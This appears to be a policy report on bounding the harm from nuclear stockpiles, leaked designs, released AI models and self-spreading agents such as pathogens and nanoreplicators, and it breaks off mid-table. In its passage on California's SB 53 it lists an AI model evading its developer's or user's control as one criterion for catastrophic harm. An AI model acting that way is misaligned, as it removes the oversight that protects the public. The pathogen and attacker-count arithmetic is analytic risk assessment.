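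Brian Toon, an atmospheric scientist who has won awards for work on nuclear winter, thinks a nuclear war could kill far more people indirectly than directly. According to *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), CISAC's summary of Toon's lecture at Stanford University, explosions could kill hundreds of millions of people. Fallout might kill a tenth as many, and environmental damage and social breakdown ten times as many. Toon considers the direct deaths fairly easy to calculate and the environmental ones hard to predict.

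Nuclear war could kill people far from the explosions by disrupting supplies, as well as through soot. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War* warns that even a limited war could sharply raise food prices and cut off water and power in distant places, because modern supply systems depend on one another and have little spare capacity.

### The case against nuclear winter

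Scientists on both sides largely agree that a great deal of soot in the stratosphere would cool the planet, but they disagree about how much would get there. Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, studied the war with 100 Hiroshima-sized bombs in *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (2018). When they started their climate model with 5 million tonnes of soot 9 to 13 kilometres up, they got about the same cooling as earlier researchers.

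They then simulated the fires, which produced 3.7 million tonnes of soot. This was not much less than earlier studies had assumed, but most of the soot stayed below about 12 kilometres, where the weather soon removed it. None of the simulations produced a nuclear winter. Any significant effect on global temperature was much smaller than in earlier studies and ended within five years.

Other modellers have objected that the Los Alamos team simulated a dry plume of smoke. Water vapour gives off heat as it condenses, which can push smoke much higher. When these modellers included moisture, soot from a firestorm reached the stratosphere at a relative humidity of about 50% or more, which is common in most of the world. This is a serious problem for the Los Alamos result only if firestorms form. According to *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020), the two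 sides also disagree about what kind of fire a bomb would start.

Researchers at Lawrence Livermore, another American weapons laboratory, simulated the same 100-bomb war in *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (2020) and found that the effect on climate depends on how much fuel burns. When 10 kilograms of fuel burned on each square metre, the soot soon left the air and the global climate did not change. When 160 kilograms burned on each square metre, in 100 simultaneous fires like the great urban firestorms of the past, soot reached the stratosphere and cooled the surface. The effect on sunlight lasted about four years, compared with 8 to 15 years in earlier work.

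Newer climate studies don't necessarily help with this question. The University of Exeter's *Nuclear War at Ukraine-Russia border could trigger years of global climate disruption* describes a 2026 simulation in which the Northern Hemisphere cools by about 1°C in the first year, Russia cools by about 5°C, and the climate takes about six years to recover. But the simulation begins with 5 million tonnes of soot already in the stratosphere, as Piacente (2026) reports in *Un conflicto nuclear en la frontera entre Ucrania y Rusia podría alterar*. It therefore estimates the effects of that much soot but doesn't test whether a war would put it there.

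Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, points out that scientists at universities and civilian agencies have long tended to find severe effects, while those at weapons laboratories have tended to doubt them. Ross argues that the laboratories benefit from an aggressive nuclear strategy, which would make less sense if an attack could starve the attacker's own country. That interest is a reason to examine the laboratories' assumptions carefully, but it doesn't show that they are wrong. The Livermore researchers did find cooling when they assumed enough fuel.

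Global cooling after a war with many burning cities counts as a worst credible case if the cities contain enough fuel. Models support each step, and large wildfires in Canada and Australia have already sent smoke into the stratosphere. But those fires lifted at most 20,000 tonnes of soot, which is 1/250 of the amount in the smallest modelled war. The estimates of two billion and five billion deaths are harder to defend as credible cases because they also rely on particular assumptions about trade, farming and government, but nobody has ruled them out. Multiplying the number of warheads by the direct deaths from each therefore doesn't give an upper bound for a large nuclear war.

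For one stolen warhead, the multiplication still gives a reasonable estimate. If a hundred bombs produced 5 million tonnes of soot, each would average 50,000 tonnes. That is about two and a half times the highest estimate for the wildfires, which did not cause a famine. The economic shock might spread much further than the smoke.

### Counting, guarding and destroying

The harm from a stockpile depends on the number of items in it, so governments can reduce that harm by tracking, protecting and disposing of the items. For nuclear weapons, they can do the same with the plutonium and highly enriched uranium that the weapons need. To check civilian stocks of these materials, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) take the last verified amount, add deliveries, subtract shipments and compare the result with what they measure. They call any difference **material unaccounted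 for**.

For example, a plant that starts the year with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 100 and ships 80 should have 520. If inspectors find 512, 8 kilograms are missing. The IAEA calls that amount of plutonium a "significant quantity" because it cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb from it.

Accounting for nuclear material works well for sealed containers, which inspectors can count, and less well for powders and liquids, which they have to measure. If a factory processes 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and its measurements could be wrong by 1%, the error could be 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. In 2005 the Sellafield nuclear site in Britain reported a shortfall of about 30 kilograms, which the operator attributed to measurement error rather than theft. Inspectors therefore also use seals and cameras, which can reveal that someone has moved material even when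 measurements are too imprecise to show it.

Guarding a stockpile is practical because it is kept in a limited number of places. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that the United States keeps 100 to 120 nuclear bombs in Europe, at six or seven bases. A thief would have to enter one of those bases and carry out something heavy. Guards can notice that the bomb is missing, and if police recover it, the thief no longer has it.

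Destroying the stockpile is the most reliable of these measures, as the history of chemical weapons shows. The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 and required its members to declare their stocks and destroy them under inspection. The United States was the last country with a declared stockpile to finish, in July 2023. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which carries out the inspections, put the total destroyed at more than 72,000 tonnes. The work took 26 years instead of the ten originally allowed, but nobody can now steal or use any of those weapons.

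Dismantling a nuclear warhead leaves its plutonium core intact. The United States stores about 20,000 cores from dismantled warheads, according to Kristensen and colleagues, which is more than the number of warheads in the world. The cores would have to be rebuilt into weapons before they could explode, so an estimate of what an attacker could do tomorrow should exclude them, but an estimate for the next twenty years should include them.

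### How long an inventory stays valid

A stockpile is fixed only for a given period, because its owner may be able to build more. Suppose the owner of the ten devices has hidden two more and can build one a month. After six months, at most 10 + 2 + 6 = 18 devices could exist. In the theft example, the owner could replace the two stolen devices in two months, and there would then be more devices in total than before the theft. A reliable upper bound therefore has to include declared items, undeclared items and possible production over a stated period.

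Nuclear arsenals currently change slowly enough for an annual count to be useful. Kristensen and Korda estimate that China went from about 600 warheads to 620 during 2025. Their count of usable warheads worldwide rose by about 130, or 1.3%, partly because they revised their estimate for Russia. The total including retired warheads is still falling, but only because Russia and the United States are dismantling old ones. North Korea's arsenal could grow by a larger percentage, since the country may have enough material for at least 90 warheads and has assembled only about 60.

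Secrecy can add more uncertainty than production does to estimates of a stockpile's size. The head of US Strategic Command said in March 2026 that Russia had stockpiled about 4,600 warheads, while Kristensen and Korda think the number is closer to 4,400. The difference is almost as large as Britain's entire stockpile. Such disagreements will be harder to settle now that New START, the treaty under which Russia and the United States declared their deployed long-range forces, has expired. Britain stopped publishing its numbers in 2021, and France announced in 2026 that it would do the same.

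Inspectors can verify the destruction only of stocks they know about. Syria joined the chemical weapons treaty in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals. In 2017 a nerve agent killed dozens of people in the Syrian town of Khan Shaykhun, and international investigators held the government responsible. Destroying the declared stock had greatly reduced Syria's capacity for chemical attacks, but a declared inventory of zero did not put an upper limit on the harm it could still do with them.

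Finally, people who have built a weapon, or have the materials and training to do so, can build more after the stockpile is gone. In *Atmospheric effects and societal consequences of regional scale nuclear conflicts* (2007), Toon, Turco and colleagues counted 32 countries without nuclear weapons programmes that already had enough fissile material for substantial arsenals of Hiroshima-sized bombs. Each of these countries had no warheads, but that limited the harm it could do with nuclear weapons only for as long as it would need to build its first bomb. In the "easy nukes" thought experiment, in which anyone can make a bomb from ordinary materials, building one would take almost no time.

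## How copying and cheap reproduction change the limit

Nobody can count the copies of a file that has spread, but an assessor can still estimate how many people could use it and how likely each of them is to attack. Suppose that n people each hold a working copy, and that each has a chance q of carrying out a successful attack in a given year. A particular holder then has a chance of 1 − q of not doing so. If the holders act independently, the chance that none of them succeeds is 1 − q multiplied by itself n times, and the chance of at least one successful attack is

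1 − (1 − q)^n

The table shows the results when q is 1 in 100,000.

| Holders | Chance of at least one attack in a year | Average attacks per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01% | 0.0001 |
| 10,000 | 9.5% | 0.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 99.995% | 10 |

The typical holder is equally harmless in every row. The risk of an attack also accumulates over time, so 10,000 holders have a 63% chance of producing at least one within ten years.

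The number of holders depends partly on cost. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) considers how many people could pay for a microbe capable of ending civilization. About two dozen people and families could afford it at $50 billion, 228 at $10 billion, and 2,755 at $1 billion. If each of those 2,755 had a one-in-a-million chance per year of creating such a plague, civilization would have an even chance of lasting 251 years. With 180,000 holders, it would have an even chance of lasting 3.8 years.

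These lifespans come from the same formula. When q is small, the time until the chance of an attack reaches one half is about 0.693 ÷ (n × q) years. For two dozen holders that is about 29,000 years, so in this example making the project 50 times cheaper divides the time by about 115. But nobody has measured q, so the one-in-a-million figure is an assumption. A billionaire who wanted to end the world would also still have to find scientists willing to help.

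Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, built a similar model with two parameters, one for the lethality of a civilization's biotechnology and one for its psychology and society. The model gives human civilization a median survival time of decades to centuries. Half of the remaining civilizations are lost in each median survival time, so only one in 10^24 would be left after 80 of them. This is hard to believe as a forecast because a society that had survived even ten medians would have had a long time to improve its defences.

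### When the holders are not independent

Copies of one design share its flaws. Suppose a design has a 50% chance of containing a mistake that makes every copy useless, and that if it works, each holder has a 2 in 100,000 chance of a successful attack each year. The average chance per holder is still 1 in 100,000. But with a million holders, the chance of at least one successful attack in a year is about 50%, whereas it would be nearly certain if holders succeeded or failed independently. The average number of successful attacks is still ten a year, because there will be either none or about twenty.

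In the most extreme case, all million holders attack together or none do. The chance of any attack in a year is then only 1 in 100,000, but if one happens, a million happen at once. An assessor who uses the formula without checking for this kind of correlation will overestimate the chance of at least one attack and may badly underestimate how many could happen together.

Imitation increases the number of attacks but does not change the chance of at least one, because nobody can imitate an attack that has not happened. If each attack inspires half an attack on average, ten original attacks lead to five more, then two or three more, and so on, for a total of about twenty.

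### Harm per attack and copies per attacker

As with the printable gun, more holders mean more attacks and more total harm, but not more harm from each copy. If one copy can kill at most 50 people, that limit stays the same when the number of holders grows from 10,000 to a million.

As the number of holders grows, the worst attacks happen more often, so people might think attacks have become deadlier even though the worst case was always possible. If one attack in a hundred kills close to 50 people, 10,000 holders will produce an attack that bad about once in 1,000 years, and a million holders will produce one about every ten years. Copying also gives more people a chance to improve the design, and an improved version needs a new estimate of worst-case harm.

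Copying raises the harm from a single incident when one attacker can use many copies together. The number of copies an attacker can afford is the budget divided by the cost of making each additional copy. At $100,000 per copy, $1 million buys ten copies. If the cost falls to $100, the same budget buys 10,000. If each copy can kill at most five people, the limit for one incident rises from 50 deaths to 50,000.

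That calculation assumes that the price of copies is the attacker's only constraint. Suppose instead that every five copies need a trained operator who costs $50,000, which adds $10,000 per copy. A thousandfold drop in the price of a copy, from $100,000 to $100, then reduces the full cost of using one from $110,000 to $10,100. The attacker can field 99 copies instead of nine, so the limit on deaths rises only elevenfold, from 45 to 495.

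If only six suitable operators would take part at any price, the attacker can use 30 copies and kill at most 150 people. Spending the remaining budget of almost $700,000 on more copies would not increase the deaths, because operators are the bottleneck input. Such a limit holds only while the bottleneck input has no substitute. If someone automates the operator's job, the attacker can again use 10,000 copies.

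Nuclear weapons have a low unit cost that most attackers can't take advantage of. The Manhattan Project cost more than $20 billion in 2023 dollars, according to Nielsen's *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023). But one American bomb with a yield of up to 1.2 megatons cost about $8,000 per kiloton, including research and testing. Nielsen estimates that the same amount of energy would cost around $50,000 per kiloton if bought as electricity.

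At $8,000 per kiloton, $1 million would pay for 125 kilotons, more than eight times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. But that is the cost to a government that already has reactors, factories and weapons laboratories, so no terrorist can buy at that price. Nielsen points out that nobody knows an easy way to make plutonium and that an international treaty controls its distribution. Thieves would avoid the production costs but would have to get past the guards.

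Governments can reduce harm from a technology whose design is already public if they can control something else it needs. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) suggests that a few closely monitored companies could supply synthetic DNA as a service, so that not everyone could buy the machines that make it. The paper also argues against research that would make weapons-grade nuclear material cheaper, since slightly cheaper nuclear energy would not make up for the added risk.

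### Easy nukes

The philosopher Bostrom asks what would have happened if no such bottleneck had existed for nuclear weapons. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction. In Bostrom's thought experiment, Szilard also discovers that anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery.

Szilard could try to keep the discovery secret, but to persuade other physicists to stop publishing he would have to explain why, which would spread the idea. The American government could close every physics department, but students would wonder why, and some would work it out. Scientists in other countries would also discover it. The government could confiscate glass and batteries, but pieces of glass would lie around for years. Bostrom expects that many cities would be destroyed and people would abandon others. In the more optimistic version, governments keep some control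 through informants, raids and harsh punishments. In the pessimistic one, society breaks down until nobody can put a bomb together.

The story illustrates the **vulnerable world hypothesis**, which holds that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world becomes much better at policing and international cooperation. Bostrom describes today's world as having limited preventive policing, limited global governance and people with a wide range of motives, including a few who would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them too. He argues that it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false, but he doesn't argue that it is true.

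Bostrom defines civilizational devastation as any event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than 50% in world economic output that lasts over a decade. With about eight billion people alive, 15% is about 1.2 billion deaths. None of the nuclear wars described in the previous section would directly kill that many people.

Whether a technology could cause devastation depends on both how easy it is to use and how much harm one use can do. Bostrom gives three examples:

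- If anyone could make a portable hydrogen bomb in an afternoon at the kitchen sink, civilization would clearly be vulnerable.
- If five semi-skilled people needed a year to make one bulky bomb of a few kilotons, most cities would probably survive.
- If the same five people could spend the year making a biological agent that killed billions from one release, a single success would be enough, and Bostrom thinks that civilization would probably last only a few years.

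If nuclear bombs were easy to make, the harm would come from the number of attackers. Bostrom says one person probably still could not devastate civilization, because they would have to take hundreds of bombs to hundreds of cities without being caught. If each trip had a 2% chance of detection and one detection ended the campaign, one person would have about a 2% chance of completing 200 trips. But if 200 strangers each made one trip, about 196 would succeed, because catching one would not stop the others.

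Even hundreds of destroyed cities might not meet the definition through direct deaths alone. If 500 attackers each destroyed a city, they would have to kill an average of 2.4 million people per city to reach 1.2 billion. The 100-kiloton bombs in the India–Pakistan scenario killed about 510,000 people each. Hydrogen bombs could be much larger. The famine study's 500-warhead war left 2.5 billion people without food, but it put all its smoke into the air at about the same time. If the attacks took place over ten years, some of the soot would fall out of the air between attacks. The economic half of the definition is easier to meet, since people who expected more attacks would leave the surviving cities.

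Bostrom's "easy nukes" scenario isn't a credible worst case, because glass, metal and a battery can't produce a nuclear explosion. His biological example is also hypothetical. Both help in working out what would happen if a bottleneck disappeared, but neither is evidence that any existing technology could do this much harm.

### How many people would do it?

Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would commit mass destruction and could not be deterred. One in a million is about 8,000 people worldwide. They might act out of ideology, hatred, revenge or delusion, or just to see what would happen. Even if nineteen in twenty of them lost interest, made mistakes or got arrested, easy nukes would still let the other 400 destroy a city each.

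The one-in-a-million figure is less clearly useful for technologies that need a team. A city of ten million people would have about ten willing attackers, but they would have no safe way to find one another, because any stranger they approached might call the police. Bostrom's argument about five-person teams depends more on organisations that bring such people together, such as Al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. Both sought nuclear and biological weapons, and Bostrom thinks they would probably have used them.

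Ordinary policing might not be enough if a destructive technology were very easy to use. If 8,000 people each tried to destroy a city and police stopped 99% of them, 80 cities would still be lost. To keep the expected loss below one city, police would have to stop about 99.99%. Bostrom imagines a system in which everyone wears cameras and microphones that AI monitors continuously. He calculates that it would cost about $140 per person per year, which is less than 1% of world output. He says almost nothing about the downsides of such surveillance because he considers them already well known.

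Reducing the number of willing attackers would also help only a little. Bostrom estimates that halving it would cut the risk from technologies of this kind by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows whether devastation would take one attacker, a thousand or a million. Cutting 8,000 willing and able attackers to 4,000, for example, would prevent devastation only if it took between 4,000 and 8,000 of them. If the required number could plausibly lie anywhere across three to six powers of ten, a factor of two covers about 5% to 10% of that range.

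The economist Robin Hanson doubts that small groups can do more and more damage with guns, germs or computers. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a 2018 post on the blog Overcoming Bias, he wrote that many people claimed this but nobody had produced a data series showing such a trend. The post quotes the futurist Anders Sandberg, who had looked for one and found that the lethality of weapons rose very quickly up to the hydrogen bomb. But per dollar, a nuclear weapon was about as lethal as an AK-47 rifle, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams. The post also quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who went further and claimed that one person working alone can kill no more people today than 2,000 years ago.

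Hanson's objection is a good reason not to assume that the harm one attacker can do rises steadily with technology. It also supports the point about bottlenecks, since weapons became more lethal without increasing what small groups could do. It is weaker evidence about sudden discoveries. Nobody could have predicted the atomic bomb from a graph of the energy in explosives up to 1944. Nielsen recounts that William Leahy, an American admiral who had taught physics and chemistry, said as an expert in explosives that the bomb would never go off.

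Hanson also worries that rare, extreme scenarios make a poor basis for policy, since extreme scenarios about too much government are just as easy to invent. This is a strong objection to building worldwide surveillance because of a thought experiment, but it doesn't affect an estimate of how much harm the technology would cause if it existed.

Nielsen takes the hypothesis seriously but proposes a rival, the **friendly world hypothesis**, the idea that it is extremely unlikely that any set of capabilities will make the end of civilization nearly inevitable, even without better policing and governance. Nielsen sees a range of possible positions between the two. Nielsen also finds Bostrom's definition a little awkward because it describes the present world largely by what it lacks, and because terms such as "governance" might not apply to beings very different from humans.

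One argument for a friendly world is that if something simple could destroy civilization, it would already have happened by chance. Nielsen replies that only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of matter have occurred by chance, whereas someone who understands the science can search for the dangerous ones. To show how a danger could go unnoticed, Nielsen imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sand made of magnesium. Its inhabitants would probably never have seen a fire, because carbon dioxide puts out most fires. But magnesium burns in carbon dioxide, so once they understood enough chemistry, one of them could set the whole surface alight. The example shows that such a planet is conceivable, but it isn't evidence that Earth resembles it.

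### One leak and many attacks

If one leaked design leads to a hundred attacks, an assessor could count one misuse or a hundred. This report counts each attack as a separate incident, but the design's owner could prevent all of them only by stopping the leak. For example, attackers used computer exploits leaked from the US National Security Agency in several separate attacks.

Harm can be counted per attack or per release. Suppose a company releases an AI model and attackers use it in 100 attacks, each of which kills 20 people and does $30 million of damage. The total harm from the release is 2,000 deaths and $3 billion of damage, though no single attack kills more than 20 people. The harm per attack is useful for planning hospital capacity in an ordinary week, but someone deciding whether to release the model needs the total. The total also needs a time limit, because attackers can keep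 using the model after the hundredth attack.

American law on the most powerful AI models uses the narrower count. California passed SB 53 in September 2025. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December and a heavily amended version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois has since enacted its own law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

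The California law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets thresholds of 50 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in property damage, for harm "arising from a single incident". The model must also do at least one of three things in that incident: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the final New York text, uses nearly identical wording but adds that a fall in share value does not count as property damage.

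Neither definition specifies what counts as a single incident. If each of the 100 attacks is a separate incident, none reaches either threshold, although their combined death toll is 40 times the casualty threshold.

A lawyer could argue that the release itself was the single incident. That reading is hard to square with the wording, because the incident must involve the model doing one of the listed things, and a company's decision to publish a model is not one of them. The argument is stronger if the model helped only once. Suppose one person used it to design a weapon and shared the design with 99 others. All 2,000 deaths then arguably arise from one incident of expert-level assistance. If 100 people each got the same help from their own copy of the model, there were 100 incidents. Only the first case might count as catastrophic, even though the number of deaths is the same in both.

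Earlier versions would have treated the example differently. The July 2025 version of SB 53 covered harm from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct" (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). New York's original law, the *Responsible AI safety and education act* (New York State Senate, 2025), had no single-incident limit. It covered "critical harm" that a developer's use, storage or release of a model had caused or materially enabled. The table applies each version to the 100 attacks, assuming the law covers the kind of role the model played in them.

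| Version | Casualty threshold | One group makes all 100 attacks | 100 unconnected attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| California bill, July 2025 | More than 100 | Above the threshold, as one scheme | Probably below |
| New York act as first signed | 100 or more | Above, with conditions | Above, with conditions |
| Final laws in both states | More than 50 | Unclear | Probably below |

The conditions in New York's first version apply when another person inflicts the harm. The developer's activities must have been a substantial factor, the attacker's conduct must have been a reasonably foreseeable and probable consequence of those activities, and it must have been reasonably possible to prevent or reduce the harm through better design or security. These conditions address the developer's responsibility directly, unlike the single-incident limit, which depends on how the harm is divided into incidents.

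The final laws are stricter in one respect, because they lower the casualty threshold from 100 to 50. A model that contributed to one attack with 60 deaths would meet the new threshold but not the earlier ones. For a copyable technology, though, this change matters less than whether the law adds up casualties from separate attacks.

These definitions determine which risks large developers have to assess and describe, and which events they have to report. They don't limit compensation, whereas the Price-Anderson Act does for reactors. A developer could comply with either AI law and still leave the risk of many small attacks out of its assessment. The first version of New York's law also banned the release of a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so how harm was counted could have determined whether a company could release a model.

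### Why nobody can recall a copy

Police can end the theft of a warhead by recovering it, but seizing a computer that holds a stolen file may not end the theft, because the thieves may have another copy or may have sent one to somebody else. To show that every copy is gone, investigators would need to know how many were made, and nobody keeps a record of that.

Destroying most of the copies achieves little, because anyone who still has one can make more. If 1,000 copies exist and investigators have a 99% chance of finding and deleting each one, ten copies would remain on average, and the chance that none would remain is less than one in 20,000. By contrast, destroying 99% of a chemical stockpile removes 99% of what anyone can use until somebody makes more.

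Bostrom writes that "We can invent but we cannot un-invent." Even if every copy disappeared, other people could discover the same thing again. For some living agents, the published information may be enough to recreate a lost sample, as the laboratory synthesis of horsepox virus suggests. Bostrom therefore thinks censorship can only gain time. That time can still be valuable, because with 10,000 holders and the chances used at the start of this section, each year of delay avoids a 9.5% chance of an attack.

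Reporting a theft of model weights, or trained parameters, is most useful before anyone has been hurt, when there may still be only a few copies. The July 2025 version of California's SB 53 required developers to report any unauthorized access to the weights. The unauthorized-access provisions in the final California and New York laws require a report only if the access results in death or injury. The developer then has 15 days to report in California, or 72 hours in New York. By the time of the first injury, the thieves could have copied the weights thousands of times. When a developer publishes the weights deliberately, as with open-weight models, there is no unauthorized access to report.

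A copy that nobody can recall may still become less dangerous. Software companies can fix the weakness that a stolen program exploits, and doctors can develop a vaccine. Such defenses can reduce q, each holder's yearly chance of success, even while n, the number of holders, keeps growing. If q falls from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million, the chance of at least one attack among 10,000 holders falls from 9.5% to about 1%. If n then grows to 100,000, the chance returns to 9.5%.

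## What limits an agent that spreads by itself

A self-spreading agent grows exponentially at first, multiplying by the same factor in each equal period. With a **doubling time** of three days, one case of a disease becomes two after three days, four after six and about 1,000 after thirty.

Releasing twice as much of a self-spreading agent only puts the outbreak ahead by one doubling time. Suppose an infection doubles every three days at first and can reach at most a million people. It reaches half of them after about 60 days if it starts from one case, and after about 57 days if it starts from two. Both outbreaks end at a million cases, whereas an attacker with twice as many bombs can do up to twice the harm.

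Growth slows as the agent runs out of targets. The **logistic equation** is the simplest description of this:

growth per day = r × N × (1 − N/K)

Here N is the number infected, K is the most that the surroundings can support, and r is the growth rate per head when N is small. Growth per head falls to r/2 when N reaches half of K, and to zero when N reaches K. Plotted over time, N forms an S-shaped curve.

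*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) lists four conditions for self-replicating machines to keep multiplying exponentially. They need plentiful inputs (materials, energy and information), somewhere to put their waste, room to move, and a low enough death rate. Growth often slows well before the materials run out. If machines spread across a surface from one point, those in the middle soon have no free space beside them, and only those at the edge can still multiply. Starting from many separate points postpones this slowdown.

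The 2009 influenza pandemic gives some evidence about how much it helps to reduce the starting quantity of a self-spreading agent. After the international alert in April, air traffic to and from Mexico fell by about 40%. *Human Mobility Networks, Travel Restrictions, and the Global Spread of 2009 H1N1 Pandemic* (Bajardi, Poletto and colleagues, 2011) fitted a model of worldwide travel to the outbreak and found that this drop delayed the virus's arrival in other countries by less than three days on average. A 90% drop would have delayed it by about two weeks, which is too short to develop and distribute a vaccine.

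Simple arithmetic gives almost the same answers. At the transmission rates in the model, cases would double about every four days. If 40% fewer infected people travel, growth in cases makes up the difference after about three-quarters of a doubling, or three days. If 90% fewer travel, it takes 3.3 doublings, or 13 days.

### The reproduction number and the final size

The **reproduction number**, R, is the average number of people whom one infected person infects when everyone else is still susceptible. If R is 0.8, then 100 initial cases lead to 80 more, then 64, and so on, for a total of 500. If the outbreak starts with 200 cases, the total is 1,000. When R is below 1, the final size of an outbreak is of the same order of magnitude as the number of initial cases, according to *The effect of host population heterogeneity on epidemic outbreaks* (2023). Such an agent therefore behaves much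 like a stockpile, and an assessor can estimate its harm in much the same way.

If R is above 1, the outbreak can grow until it runs short of hosts. Diekmann, Inaba and Thieme (2025), in *Mathematical epidemiology of infectious diseases*, explain that the turning point comes when the susceptible share of the population falls to 1/R, because each case then infects only one other person on average. But many people are already infectious by then, so the total keeps rising. The share of people who have caught the disease by the end, z, is the solution of the **final-size equation**:

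z = 1 − e^(−Rz)

To see why, suppose that a share z of the population eventually catches the disease. Each infected person makes R infectious contacts on average, so the average person receives Rz. If these contacts fall on people at random, the chance of receiving none, and so escaping infection, is e^(−Rz). When R is 2 and z is 80%, the average person receives 1.6 infectious contacts and about 20% of people receive none, which matches the 20% who were never infected.

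| R | Share infected at the turning point | Final share infected |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 9% | 18% |
| 1.5 | 33% | 58% |
| 2 | 50% | 80% |
| 3 | 67% | 94% |
| 5 | 80% | 99% |

The final size of an outbreak rises steeply just above R = 1 and then flattens. The estimate of infections is nearly the same whether R is 3 or 5, but if an assessor is unsure whether R is 0.9 or 1.5, the estimate could be a handful of people or more than half the country.

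*Modeling complex systems* (2021) shows that the time between one infection and the next doesn't affect the share of the population eventually infected. Two diseases with an R of 2 both infect 80% of the population, even if one takes three days to pass from person to person and the other takes thirty. The slower one takes ten times as long, which gives defenders far more time to act.

The starting quantity has very little effect on the total number of infections. *Stochastic epidemic models* (2009) gives a version of the equation that includes ε, the share of people infected at the start: 1 − z = (1 − ε)e^(−Rz). In a country of ten million people, with R = 2, doubling the initial infections from 1,000 to 2,000 adds only about 340 cases to a total of almost eight million, because most of the extra thousand people would have caught the disease anyway.

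A larger release makes an epidemic more likely but barely makes it bigger. The starting quantity matters more when it is tiny, because a small outbreak can die out by chance. If R is 1.5 and each case infects a random number of people around that average, a single case has a 42% chance of failing to start an epidemic. The chance that ten cases all fail is about one in 6,000. Real introductions may fail more often, because an epidemic is less likely to take hold if some people are much more infectious than others (*The Waiting Time for Inter-Country Spread of Pandemic Influenza*). *Early intervention is the key to success in COVID-19 control* simulated New Zealand's response to Covid-19 and found that closing the border five days later lowered the chance of eliminating the virus from 66% to 55%.

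### When the final-size equation is wrong

The equation assumes that people mix at random, everyone is equally susceptible, nobody catches the disease twice, and nobody responds to the outbreak.

If susceptibility varies, the equation overestimates the epidemic's size. *From Individual-Based Stochastic Epidemics to Heterogeneous SIR Equations* (Izyumtseva, KhudaBukhsh and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for a given average susceptibility, the epidemic is largest when everyone is equally susceptible. Otherwise the most susceptible people catch the disease first, and those who remain are harder to infect. Suppose, as an extreme case, that half the population is immune and the other half is twice as susceptible as average. With R = 2, the epidemic infects 40% of people instead of 80%.

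The equation can also underestimate the size of an epidemic, so an average R is not enough to set an upper bound. Bizzotto, Ball and Britton (2026), in *Bounds on R₀ and final epidemic size*, calculate the largest and smallest possible epidemics when researchers know how many people each group infects but not whom. If every group infects the same number, no pattern of mixing can produce a larger epidemic than the simple equation predicts. But if half the population infects three people each and the other half infects nobody, the average is 1.5, and the simple equation predicts that the epidemic infects 58% of the population. The formula of Bizzotto and colleagues shows that it could infect up to 67%, because the infectious half might infect mostly one another.

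The equation's assumption that nobody responds usually matters most. People who hear about a deadly disease stay at home, and governments close schools and borders, all of which lower R. Because the equation leaves out these responses, it is useful for a worst-case estimate of infections. The harm also depends on the share of infected people who die, which can rise when hospitals are full.

### Freitas's limits on runaway machines

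The most thorough attempt to find every limit on a self-spreading agent concerns a hypothetical one. In 1986 the engineer Eric Drexler warned that microscopic self-copying machines might consume all living things, a scenario known as "gray goo". In April 2000, the month Joy's essay appeared, the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas tried to calculate how fast this could happen. *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000) examines the possible limits one at a time.

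**Material.** The machines would consist largely of carbon. Living things weigh about 5 × 10^15 kilograms in total and contain about 1.1 × 10^15 kilograms of carbon. Rocks hold far more carbon but too little usable energy. Some designs would also need more sulphur than living things contain, which could make copying up to 41 times slower, but a better design might avoid this.

**Copying time.** Freitas estimates that the simplest possible machine would have about 70 million atoms and take about 100 seconds to copy itself. The fastest bacteria take 15 to 20 minutes. Starting from one machine, using up the full carbon supply would take 109 doublings, or about three hours, but only about two hours if each new part starts working as soon as it is finished. Starting with two machines would save 100 seconds.

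**Dispersal.** Machines that drift on the wind at 10 metres per second would need about 30 days to cover the Earth from one starting point. With evenly spaced starting points, the time falls with the square root of their number, to three days for 100 points and six hours for 10,000. Starting with a hundred machines in one place instead of a single machine saves less than twelve minutes of copying, so where the machines start matters much more than how many there are.

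**Energy.** The living matter on a typical square metre of land contains about 100 megajoules of usable chemical energy, at least ten times what sunlight delivers there in a working day. Burning it all would use only 0.5% of the oxygen in the air. But diamond-like machines contain more energy than the material they would consume, so they might not be able to convert all of it.

**Waste heat** is the tightest of the limits. Freitas assumes that building each kilogram of machines gives off 100 megajoules of heat. By his figures, the last doubling releases about 5 × 10^23 joules, which the Earth has to radiate into space. A warmer surface radiates more. At 285 kelvin (12°C), four degrees above the starting temperature in this simplified model, the Earth could lose about 10^16 watts more than it absorbs from the sun. At that rate, losing the heat would take 5 × 10^7 seconds, or roughly 20 months.

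The table shows how long the last doubling takes at other temperatures and with more efficient machines.

| Average surface temperature | 100 megajoules per kg | 10 megajoules per kg | 0.1 megajoules per kg |
|---|---|---|---|
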